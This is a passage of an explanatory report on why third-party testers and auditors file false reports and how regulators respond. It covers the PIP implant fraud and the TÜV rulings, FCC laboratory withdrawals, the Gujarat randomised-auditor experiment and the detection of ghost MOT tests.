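Nobody went back to count the actual violations, so the study can't show which auditors were right. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply run better factories. The result about payment supports the same conclusion as the Chilean study, but it is weaker evidence because the Chilean study compared the same car before and after a rival arrived.

Causes besides money may explain the other results. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may even take bribes. But Short and colleagues also suggest that people look for problems they already know about, so an auditor who found problems with overtime last year may check overtime again and miss a new hazard. Poorly trained auditors may miss problems they would willingly have reported.

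Some auditors also soften their reports deliberately. Auditors gave Human Rights Watch examples of requests to delete findings, or to pass on the serious ones by word of mouth or in a separate email to keep them out of the report. An auditor who agrees to this knows what the report leaves out, but one who gives a helpful manager the benefit of the doubt and decides that a blocked exit is a temporary lapse may sincerely believe that the report is fair. As Duflo and colleagues recount, the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

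Laboratory measurements leave room for the same bias. Suppose a product is exactly at the limit, so that half of all honest readings pass. An analyst who accepts every pass, but repeats a failed reading once "to rule out a mistake", will pass the product 75% of the time. Each reading is genuine, and checking a surprising result sounds like good practice. A few such habits could produce part of the jump at 20% THC, but not two identical sets of guinea pig weights.

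The threat of a penalty does little to reduce this bias, because analysts who think they are honest don't weigh *q* against *L*. A regulator would also struggle to punish them, because the analysts can defend each decision separately. Requiring analysts to repeat passing tests as often as failing ones, and to report every reading, would help more.

Still, money can influence unconscious bias. In the Gujarat experiment, the same auditors worked both at plants that had hired them in the usual way and at plants that could neither choose nor pay them. They reported more truthfully at the second group, where someone also rechecked their readings.

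## Why accreditors, authorities and courts did not prevent it

Accreditation bodies had assessed or regulators had accepted most of the testers in these cases, and people harmed by a false report could in principle sue. Yet testers often made false statements for years before any accreditor or regulator acted.

### What an accreditation visit examines

A laboratory that wants accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 tells an accreditation body which tests it wants to offer and sends in its written procedures. Assessors who know the field then visit to check that staff are properly trained, instrument calibrations are up to date, and the laboratory knows how large its measurement errors are. They watch engineers run a few tests and read a sample of finished reports and the records behind them. The laboratory also takes part in comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same item and an organiser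 checks whether their results agree. It has to correct any serious shortcomings before it gets accreditation.

Radio laboratories in the FCC's programme go through this assessment at least every two years. Assessors normally agree the date in advance because the right people and equipment have to be there. The laboratory pays the accreditation body, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a manufacturer pays the laboratory. EU law reduces this problem by giving each member state a single, non-profit national accreditation body, so a laboratory generally can't shop around for a lenient one. A laboratory in China that wants to test for the American market has some choice, because three accreditation bodies may assess laboratories in countries without a mutual recognition agreement, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies,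 Measurement Facilities* (2025).

A visit like this is good evidence of ability, since a laboratory that can't run a test will struggle to run one in front of an expert. It is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a dishonest laboratory can also run the test properly while the expert is watching, much as a manufacturer can send in a golden sample. ISO/IEC 17025 requires impartiality, but assessors mostly have to judge it from policies, contracts and organisation charts.

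SLG-CPC held its accreditation while it was filing the reports that the FCC now disputes. Nothing in the FCC's order suggests that the accreditation body was lenient, and a sample of files would probably not have helped. Suppose an assessor had picked ten of the laboratory's roughly 300 FCC files at random. About one file in ten was on the FCC's list, so the chance of picking at least one of them is

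1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

But the assessor would need two reports from the same group to see the copying. The FCC's 14 groups contain 27 such pairs, out of 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 possible pairs of files. Ten files make 45 pairs, so the chance of finding a match among them is at most

45 × 27 / 44,850 ≈ 2.7%.

The assessor probably could not have recognised a suspect report without evidence from the original records. An accreditation body could do much better by asking for all of a laboratory's data files and searching them for duplicates by computer.

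### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body to approve them, and PIP hired the German testing group TÜV Rheinland. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, describes what TÜV was hired to do. From 1997, TÜV assessed PIP's quality system, its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design file. PIP submitted the design on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified it 19 days later. The file named a silicone gel supplied by NuSil.

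From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel of its own, made with industrial silicone. TÜV's auditors announced their visits to management, and PIP hid its own gel before the annual checks, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021), a regional court of appeal. The auditors saw batch records and manufacturing instructions that mentioned only the approved gel. *Prothèses PIP*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that they checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. According to a commercial court in Toulon, TÜV never took an implant from the production line to analyse its contents.

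On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency, AFSSAPS, visited the factory and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the file. TÜV suspended its certificates, and PIP went into liquidation before the end of the month. A court later sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud (Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018)).

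The unapproved gel could cause inflammation and the implants risked rupturing early, so the French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and more than 18,000 had had them removed by the time of a 2018 court ruling. The French agency recorded more than 7,500 ruptures, according to another article headed *Prothèses PIP* in Le Quotidien du Médecin. That article puts the number of women with the implants worldwide at 300,000, while FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* puts it at more than 400,000, in 68 countries. Some of these women may have had implants with the approved gel, since TÜV says PIP used the unapproved gel "at least temporarily".

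PIP's purchase records contained the evidence of the fraud. The company bought much less NuSil gel from 2002 onwards and none at all in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of these implants that year. At a typical 300 grams each, they needed about six tonnes of gel. TÜV's auditors reviewed the purchasing department several times between November 2004 and February 2009. They told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

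The health authorities and the certifier, TÜV, had different information. French officials suspended the implants in December 2000, then lifted the suspension four months later after examining documents that PIP supplied. American officials had refused in May 2000 to allow PIP's silicone implants on the market, but TÜV says nobody told it about that decision. TÜV also says that surgeons reported ruptures to the authorities rather than to it, and that these reports showed nothing unusual until late 2009. Nobody combined the authorities' information about how the implants performed with the information TÜV could get about what PIP bought.

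### What the courts expected of TÜV

The women could not recover much from PIP. Its insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Many of them and several distributors therefore sued TÜV.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body. The EU court ruled in February 2017, in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.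 The court left it to national law to decide when a notified body must pay damages. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) points out that the judgment clarified TÜV's role more than it settled TÜV's liability.

The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower court had found no sign that TÜV had such evidence. In 2020, the German court ruled in another woman's case that the law on notified bodies protects patients, so a breach can entitle them to damages. It sent that case back to the lower court.

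French courts contradicted each other. In November 2013 the Toulon court held TÜV liable, and TÜV paid 1,700 women a total of €5.8 million in provisional damages. In July 2015 the court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment and found that TÜV had met its obligations (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*). In a second case, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*, a Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of some 20,000 women in 14 countries, or about €60 million in total.

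The Cour de cassation then quashed the 2015 ruling in October 2018 and sent the first case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In February 2021 the Aix court ruled on the second case and this time found TÜV at fault. It held that a proper check would have revealed the mismatch between gel and implants, that this called for unannounced visits, and that such visits would necessarily have exposed the hidden gel. The Paris court also ruled against TÜV that May.

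On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation accepted the core of this reasoning. It called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and stressed that the auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing accounts. But it quashed part of the Aix ruling, which had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001 onwards. The fraud did not begin until late 2002, and by the Aix court's own account the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

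France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault in the PIP breast implant case but reopened the question of which women and distributors TÜV had to compensate. Two differing accounts of the outcome are therefore both defensible. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) reported that the court had quashed all or part of the rulings from three courts of appeal and sent the matter to a court in Lyon. In two rulings in 2024, the Cour de cassation again held that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced or targeted inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

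TÜV has called the fraud "undetectable". It says its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. The criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud, but TÜV could still have been careless, since a careless auditor is easier to deceive. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warned notified bodies that a manufacturer's fraud may not be a defence if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it.

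TÜV's best argument is that comparing gel purchases with implant production is hard. An auditor would have to find the orders for one gel among those for many materials, allow for stocks and cancelled orders, and separate this type of implant from PIP's others. This might excuse an auditor who missed one year of low purchases. The argument is less convincing for a year with no purchases, because PIP would have needed tonnes of gel in storage, and an auditor could have asked to see it.

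The German and French courts started from the same rule and differed mainly about the facts. Under that rule, a certifier that looks at fewer records will find fewer warning signs and so have fewer duties. The French rulings only partly correct this problem, because they rely on the auditors' admission that they had checked the purchasing accounts. A certifier whose auditors had never opened those accounts might have had a stronger defence.

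Damages can make a certifier take more care, even one that would never take a bribe. But the courts were still considering TÜV's liability 14 years after the discovery, and a manager deciding how many days to spend on an audit may give little weight to a judgment that far off.

### New European rules for notified bodies

In September 2013, the European Commission responded to the PIP case by recommending that notified bodies visit every manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and more often for risky devices. It also recommended that auditors compare the amount of key raw material a company bought with the number of devices it made, a check that might have caught PIP.

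A separate regulation that month introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other countries join the national authority when it assesses a notified body. Until then, each country had assessed its own notified bodies, even though their certificates were valid throughout the EU. A lenient authority could therefore put patients in every other member state at risk.

The 2017 medical device regulation made unannounced audits a legal requirement, but only once every five years. At that minimum, PIP would have faced one or perhaps two during the seven and a half years of its fraud. The auditors must also test a sample of the devices or of material from the production process. Such a visit is well suited to detecting a fraud like PIP's, which left drums of the wrong gel in a factory. Judging by Chile's weekly visits to its vehicle inspection stations, it would be less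 effective against a technician who changes a number on a computer.

Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the scandal broke, and fewer than 60 by the time a new regulation passed in 2017. Some left voluntarily, so the drop overstates how many lost their designation for poor work. It also excludes bodies that stayed but had to stop certifying certain types of device. The new regulation required every body to apply again. Only about 20 had been designated when it took effect in May 2021, 36 by late 2022 and around 50 by 2025.

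This left too few auditors for the work. In 2022, about 22,800 certificates issued under the old rules were still valid, and 17,095 of them were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Devices approved under the old rules can therefore stay on sale, subject to conditions, for more than a decade after the EU decided those rules were too weak. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the regulation less burdensome.

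The delay probably had more to do with the regulation's other changes than with its anti-fraud measures. The regulation also demanded more clinical evidence and moved many products into higher risk classes, and each of those changes takes far more hours than a surprise visit every five years. But a shortage of notified bodies makes it harder for an authority to shut down a bad one, because that body's clients would have to join the queue at another.

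### Withdrawing recognition

A regulator can punish a laboratory by refusing to accept its results. If the laboratory earns most of its revenue from testing products for that regulator's market, lost business can be the largest part of *L*, what it loses if caught. The FCC used this power often in 2025 and 2026, but nearly always because of who owned the laboratory.

The rules the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in May 2025 bar recognition of any laboratory in which a "prohibited entity" holds 10% or more. The US Commerce Department has designated China a foreign adversary, so a 10% stake held by the Chinese state is enough to disqualify a laboratory. The FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories on 8 September, the day the rules formally took effect, and refused to renew the recognition of two others. According to the FCC, ownership-based refusals and withdrawals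 had reached 23 by July 2026.

The quality of the testing mattered little in two FCC orders from February 2026. TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), a joint venture between a company in the TÜV Rheinland group and a Chinese state-owned enterprise, had done tests that contributed to hundreds of equipment approvals. It told the FCC that its testing record was unblemished, that the German side ran the business, and that it would address any specific security risk the agency named. The FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) does not dispute the testing record, but relies on the state company's 49% stake and its right to appoint two of the five directors. A second *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), issued 13 days later, concerns CVC Testing Technology (Shenzhen), which had supported only about ten approvals since 2023. It also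 rests on state ownership and alleges no false data.

The SGS-CSTC laboratory in Shenzhen had an even better claim to independence. D'Attaray reports that a subsidiary of the Swiss group SGS owned 85% of it, appointed seven of its ten directors and chose the general manager. The laboratory still lost its recognition in November because the Chinese state company's 15% stake was over the limit.

The FCC's reasons for the rule concern what a hostile government could do with a laboratory it owns. A laboratory sees new products before they go on sale, and the government could order it to pass on the designs or could influence its test results. These risks may well justify the rule, but they are not evidence that a state-owned laboratory has falsified anything.

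So far, state ownership and falsified data have not appeared together at the same laboratory. In its orders, the FCC alleges copied data at SLG-CPC and STS but does not mention state ownership at either. The FCC could find out whether state ownership predicts falsification by comparing how often reports from both kinds of laboratory contain duplicate data. It has the reports but has published no such comparison. In its press releases, it tends to blur the distinction by calling both kinds "bad labs".

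Ownership is also much easier to prove than an allegation of false data, which requires showing who copied what and whether they meant to. The FCC can read ownership in a company's articles of association, and the Ningbo laboratory supplied its own. Even so, that case took five months from the first notice to the withdrawal.

In October 2026 the FCC voted to exclude laboratories in countries without a reciprocal agreement. The vote was unanimous, according to Neenan (2026) in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*. The exclusion applies regardless of who owns a laboratory or how well it tests. In December 2028 it will remove SLG-CPC and STS from the programme, if they are still in it, along with every honest laboratory in China.

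Withdrawal also gives buyers only limited protection. The ownership orders invalidate only tests done after the date of the order, so products the laboratory tested earlier stay on sale. That makes sense if nobody doubts the earlier results, but if the reports were false, the regulator would also have to reopen the approvals that relied on them.

### The FCC's April 2026 rule

On 30 April 2026 the FCC adopted further changes, most of which took effect in June. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) describes an incentive to use what it calls trusted laboratories, meaning those in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements. When a certifier has to ask FCC staff for guidance on a new technology, the answer can take months. Applications for products tested by a trusted laboratory now join a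 shorter queue.

The FCC offers no evidence that trusted laboratories falsify fewer reports. It argues mainly that it can investigate them more easily. American laboratories must answer its questions by law, while it says some foreign companies have used the international rules on serving legal documents to avoid answering. This could make a laboratory more honest by raising its chance of being caught.

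Laboratories and certifiers must also tell the FCC how many people work on FCC tests and approvals, and where. This could reveal a certifier with an American address whose reviewers all work elsewhere. The FCC estimates that the reporting costs the whole industry only about $16,000 a year.

The rule mostly explains existing law on false reports. A laboratory that submits false results may breach the FCC's general duty of truthfulness, which covers even an unintended falsehood if the laboratory had no reasonable basis for believing it. A certifier that wilfully or repeatedly submits fraudulent or unreliable results may no longer meet the conditions for recognition. The FCC used the truthfulness rule against SLG-CPC less than six weeks later. It also told its staff to revise the procedures for checking products already on sale and to make significant failures public.

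The most promising change for catching falsified data may be a confidential channel for reporting suspected violations. An engineer told to paste old data into a new report knows that it is false without seeing a second report. But people in the industry may keep quiet to protect their business relationships, as the US Justice Department told the FCC. The fraud at Daihatsu came to light after someone went to an outside body.

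## Changing who chooses and pays the tester

Accreditors, regulators and courts supervise testers, but they usually let the client choose and pay the tester. In 2009 four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India, began an experiment that took both roles away from the client. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

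### Audits that nobody trusted

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for failing to stop factories dumping effluent into the Kharicut irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered outside audits of heavily polluting plants. This account comes from 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, a non-profit that evaluates development programmes, supported the experiment. Under the scheme, an auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

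The formal safeguards were strict. Each audit team had to have four members with specified degrees, be recertified every two years, and audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification and have its reports on other plants voided. A plant that filed no report risked closure.

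But the plant still hired and paid the auditor. In the experiment's comparison group, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit (about $480 at the time), while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, partly because the board did nothing with the results. The court refused and told the board to use the data, as TaxGuru reports.

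### Four changes at once

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them into a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
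- Engineering colleges retested a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced. The typical retest took place ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the retests earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000 rupees. The researchers scored each auditor by taking the difference between its reading and the retest for each pollutant and dividing it by the standard deviation of the retests, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results.

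Near the end of the second year, the colleges also retested plants under the old rules. Those plants' auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

### False passes fell by four-fifths

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Retests within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
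| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

(These figures follow from the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues and cover all pollutants.)

The 29-point gap is the estimate of false passes under the old rules. A single mismatch would prove little, because a plant's wastewater can change from week to week. But real changes should go in both directions and roughly cancel out over more than 500 pairs of readings.

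Auditors under the old rules also tended to report results just inside the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of their readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the retests. The retests found 59% of plants over the limit, while the auditors reported only 7%. The retests also found more very clean plants. A bribed auditor has no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so many auditors had probably measured nothing and written down a passing number.

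The reform cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the retests. The reform did nothing about plants that filed no audit, which made up about 30% of each group. Plants in both groups also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could still run their pollution controls properly on those days.

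About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, that was about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the average reading was 191.

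The improvement came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The board's enforcement habits help to explain this. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face these penalties even if its report was honest.

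The average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. The researchers had reason to believe those readings, because the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. However, the experiment found no clear effect on air pollution alone.

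### The same firm under both systems

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Without these firms, the results could also be explained by the more honest firms signing up for the reformed system and leaving the old one to the rest. The reform would then have sorted auditors without changing how any of them behaved.

The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at plants in the reformed system than at other plants it tested. The gap across all firms was 15 points, so the result does not seem to come from different firms working in each system. It also does not seem to come from higher fees giving firms more money for equipment and staff, since that should have improved their work under both systems.

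This comparison follows firms, not individuals, so a firm could have sent its most careful team to the plants where it expected retests. The same comparison using the gap between audits and retests gave a less certain estimate, because it had far fewer readings. Even so, it is hard to see how stricter accreditation would have fixed the old system, since at least some of the firms filing false reports filed much better ones when someone other than the plant chose and paid them.

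### Which change mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. An auditor that expects no retest can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Retests help less if clients can choose their auditor, because lenient auditors will still attract clients. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

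The higher fee alone probably did not make auditors honest. The researchers estimated that taking readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the reformed system paid only 21,000 rupees more than the old one. The new fee made honest work affordable, but auditors could still earn more by taking the fee and measuring nothing. They must have had some other reason to measure, most likely the fear that retests would expose them and cost them future work, although nobody had announced a penalty for inaccuracy in the first year.

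During the first year, auditors in the reformed system reported less and less pollution, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution levels they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while levels reported under the old rules stayed roughly flat. The plants were unlikely to have suddenly become so much dirtier, so the bonus probably made auditors report more truthfully.

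But every auditor in the reformed system started receiving accuracy pay at the same time, and two other changes could have contributed to the jump. The researchers had shown auditors how they scored on their first-year readings, and auditors were reassigned to plants for the new year. The researchers also had no first-year retests under the old rules, so for that year they could compare what the two groups of auditors reported but not how accurate they were.

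Weaker evidence suggests that retests help even when clients still choose and pay the auditor. After the colleges had retested a plant under the old rules, its audit firm reported more accurately at other plants under those rules. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but a regulator that cannot take control of hiring might still gain something from retesting.

### What it cost and what Gujarat kept

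The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring and some of the plants' spending on pollution control. They valued the reduction in pollution at $7,300. The cost estimate leaves out the expense of running new pollution equipment, and the benefit estimate depends on assumptions about the harm that each unit of pollution does. The extra audit fee alone was only about $420. The researchers had raised the money for the pool, so the experiment did not test whether a government could collect it from plants.

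The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the scheme existed by court order, so the reform also needed the High Court's approval, which came only in 2015. Since March of that year, software has assigned auditors across the state at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff choose which plants each auditor inspects. Plants pay a fixed fee, but it is less clear whether the money goes through a common pool or straight to the auditor. Random assignment was still in use for the 2020–21 audits (Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020)).

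Gujarat did not keep the retests that researchers had used to check whether the audit reports were true. At the launch, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that auditors would have their work "double-checked for accuracy". By 2019, according to 3ie, officials were reading the audit reports themselves, but nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official said that the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later.

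*Other important issues*, part of a 2022 report by India's national auditor (CAG), reviews the scheme's audits of 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. It found that the plants' auditors recorded air readings that did not match those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors, but it did not say whether the auditors' figures were too low. The plants included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the small and medium-sized factories in the experiment. The state also abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, which would have made retesting harder. Nobody appears to have measured whether the 80% fall in false passes lasted.

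Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but changed nothing. Neither already had outside auditors, so each would have had to set up audits before it could reform them.

In August 2025 India adopted national rules that require random assignment of registered environmental auditors (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025)). The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also let auditors accept audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project, and it is unclear how random assignment applies to these audits. In June 2026 the environment minister promoted the audits as a way to curb illegal mining (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026)). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees, rotation and repeat audits by regulators. That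 is close to the package Gujarat tested, with rotation added.

### Remedies that leave the client in charge

Governments have usually preferred smaller changes, such as rotation, which makes a client change testers after a fixed number of years. Rotation can stop auditors from becoming too friendly with managers or used to a site's problems. Such familiarity may be why the factory auditors that Short and colleagues studied reported fewer violations on return visits.

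Rotation also reduces what a tester can lose by failing a client. Suppose a client brings in $1,000 of profit a year for ten years, and has a one in five chance of leaving if the tester fails it. Failing the client then costs the tester up to $2,000 in expected profit. Under a three-year limit, a tester at the end of its first year has only $2,000 of profit left to lose, so failing the client costs it $400 in expected profit. But rotation doesn't change what the tester saves by skipping the work. The client also picks the next tester, so a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

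Gujarat already had a three-year limit when the researchers found the 29-point gap, so rotation was clearly not enough there. It may have done some good, but nobody measured the audits without it. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, supported compulsory rotation for auditors of public companies, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

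That law did restrict the other services auditors can sell to companies they audit, and a later law did the same for credit rating agencies. India's 2025 rules bar auditors from checking their own earlier work for a client. These bans remove the temptation to approve a company's accounts to protect a larger consulting contract. They would probably have achieved little in Gujarat, where the audit fee alone created the conflict of interest.

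The case for disclosing conflicts of interest is even weaker there. It was common knowledge in Gujarat that plants chose and paid their auditors, but that knowledge did not make the reports more accurate, and the board stopped relying on them. Disclosure is more useful when readers can turn to another source.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront. An agency that gave a low rating could keep its fee for that job, but it could still lose the next one. Separating the staff who judge products from the tester's business side may do more. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the size of the disagreement between them predicted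 later downgrades. An agency can hold a more accurate view internally than the one it publishes, so a regulator might learn a lot by asking for both.

### Expertise, quality and capture

A random draw can send a tester to a product it doesn't understand. It also separates testers from clients whose operations they have spent months learning. These problems mattered little for Gujarat's textile plants, where every auditor measured the same few pollutants by standard methods. A company's accounts or a medical implant takes longer to understand, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning testers for several years in such cases. The regulator could also limit the draw to testers with the right skills, but if only two qualify, the client can easily guess who is coming.

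Testers that cannot win clients by doing better work may also stop trying to improve. A separate paper by the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even under Gujarat's old rules, which suggests that some plants valued good auditors. Random assignment with a flat fee removes that reward, but it also removes the much stronger pressure to be cheap and lenient, so it seems worthwhile in a market like Gujarat's. It would seem less worthwhile where clients want to know what is wrong with their products.

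Paying auditors for accuracy can restore some of the reward for good work, but only if someone can determine the right answer. A second laboratory can measure the same wastewater outlet, but an auditor's opinion that a factory's quality procedures are adequate is harder to check, and paying auditors to agree with a second opinion could teach them to give conventional answers. The fee also needs regular updating, because if costs rise and the fee doesn't, auditors will again have a reason to skip measurements.

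The most serious objection is that whoever assigns the auditors may not be independent. In the experiment, outside researchers with no stake in Gujarat's industry assigned them. A government office may face pressure from politicians or factory owners, and it may own some of the factories. Software that draws names at random removes much of an official's discretion, but someone still decides which auditors are on the list and what they earn. A plant can also offer the auditor a bribe after the draw, though it has to approach someone it did not choose.

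Officials can also interfere after the audit. Under India's 2025 rules, a government officer's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things and written by the law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur, objects that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another and that nobody has to publish the audit reports. An officer who measures again at the plant could correct a dishonest auditor, but an officer under pressure could overrule an honest one. Without the audit reports, outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

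## Recording the test while it is done

When an auditor and an official give different figures for the same chimney, a recording made during the measurement may show who is right. A good recording can prove that a particular object was tested at a particular time and that the instrument gave certain readings. A laboratory that pasted old data into a new report has no such recording, so it has to stage one or find an excuse for not having it.

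### Photographs, time stamps and raw data

A photograph can show that the object was present, and a video can also show what the tester did with it. A phone can also record the time and its location in the file. But someone can change the phone's clock, so the time an outside computer received the file is better evidence than the time stored in it.

If the instrument sends its readings straight to the authority, the technician can't type in false ones. But the readings can still come from the wrong object, as they did with Mexico City's donor cars.

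An audit trail is a log that preserves every version of a result. When a measurement ends, the software stores the raw data with the time, the operator's login and the instrument's settings. If someone later changes a value, the software keeps the old value and records who changed it and when. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires laboratories to keep the original and amended data. A customer's auditor at the aluminium maker Sapa would have had a list of the altered strength results if the company had kept a trail like this.

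That assumes the supervisor who led the scheme could not have switched it off. The Chinese certifier Pinzhixin altered old data on the regulator's own platform to invent an audit. It is safer for the laboratory to send a copy of the data to an outside body as it takes each measurement. If the data are confidential, it can send a hash instead, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone later alters even one digit, the file will no longer match the hash. Neither method catches a laboratory that runs a test three times and starts the log only for the third. To catch that, the instrument has to number every run, so that unlogged runs leave a gap in the numbers.

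### Ghost MOTs

Most cars in Great Britain need a yearly roadworthiness test, the MOT, once they are three years old. Private garages do the tests and enter the results in an online system owned by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). In a ghost test, the tester enters a pass for a vehicle that isn't there. Ghost tests make up nearly 80% of fraudulent MOTs, according to DVSA's *MOT fraudsters handed suspended sentences for untested vehicles* (2026).

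In the Bristol case it describes, a mechanic, Jamie Lee, sent registration numbers to a tester, Owain Shaw, who passed 223 vehicles without testing them. Lee paid him £11,428, or about £51 per vehicle. On 29 September 2023, investigators watching the garage from outside and monitoring the online system saw Shaw issue a certificate in under a minute, with no sign of the vehicle. They then found other tests that had finished impossibly fast. In January 2026 a court gave both men suspended prison sentences.

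The time stamps that helped to convict Shaw were already in the system. The DVSA also uses software to flag suspicious tests, and it can check whether number-plate cameras recorded the vehicle near the garage, according to its post *How we're tackling MOT fraud*. A fraudster could beat the timing check by waiting. One tester commented under the post that a fraudster can log a car on by phone from anywhere, wait 40 minutes and log off.

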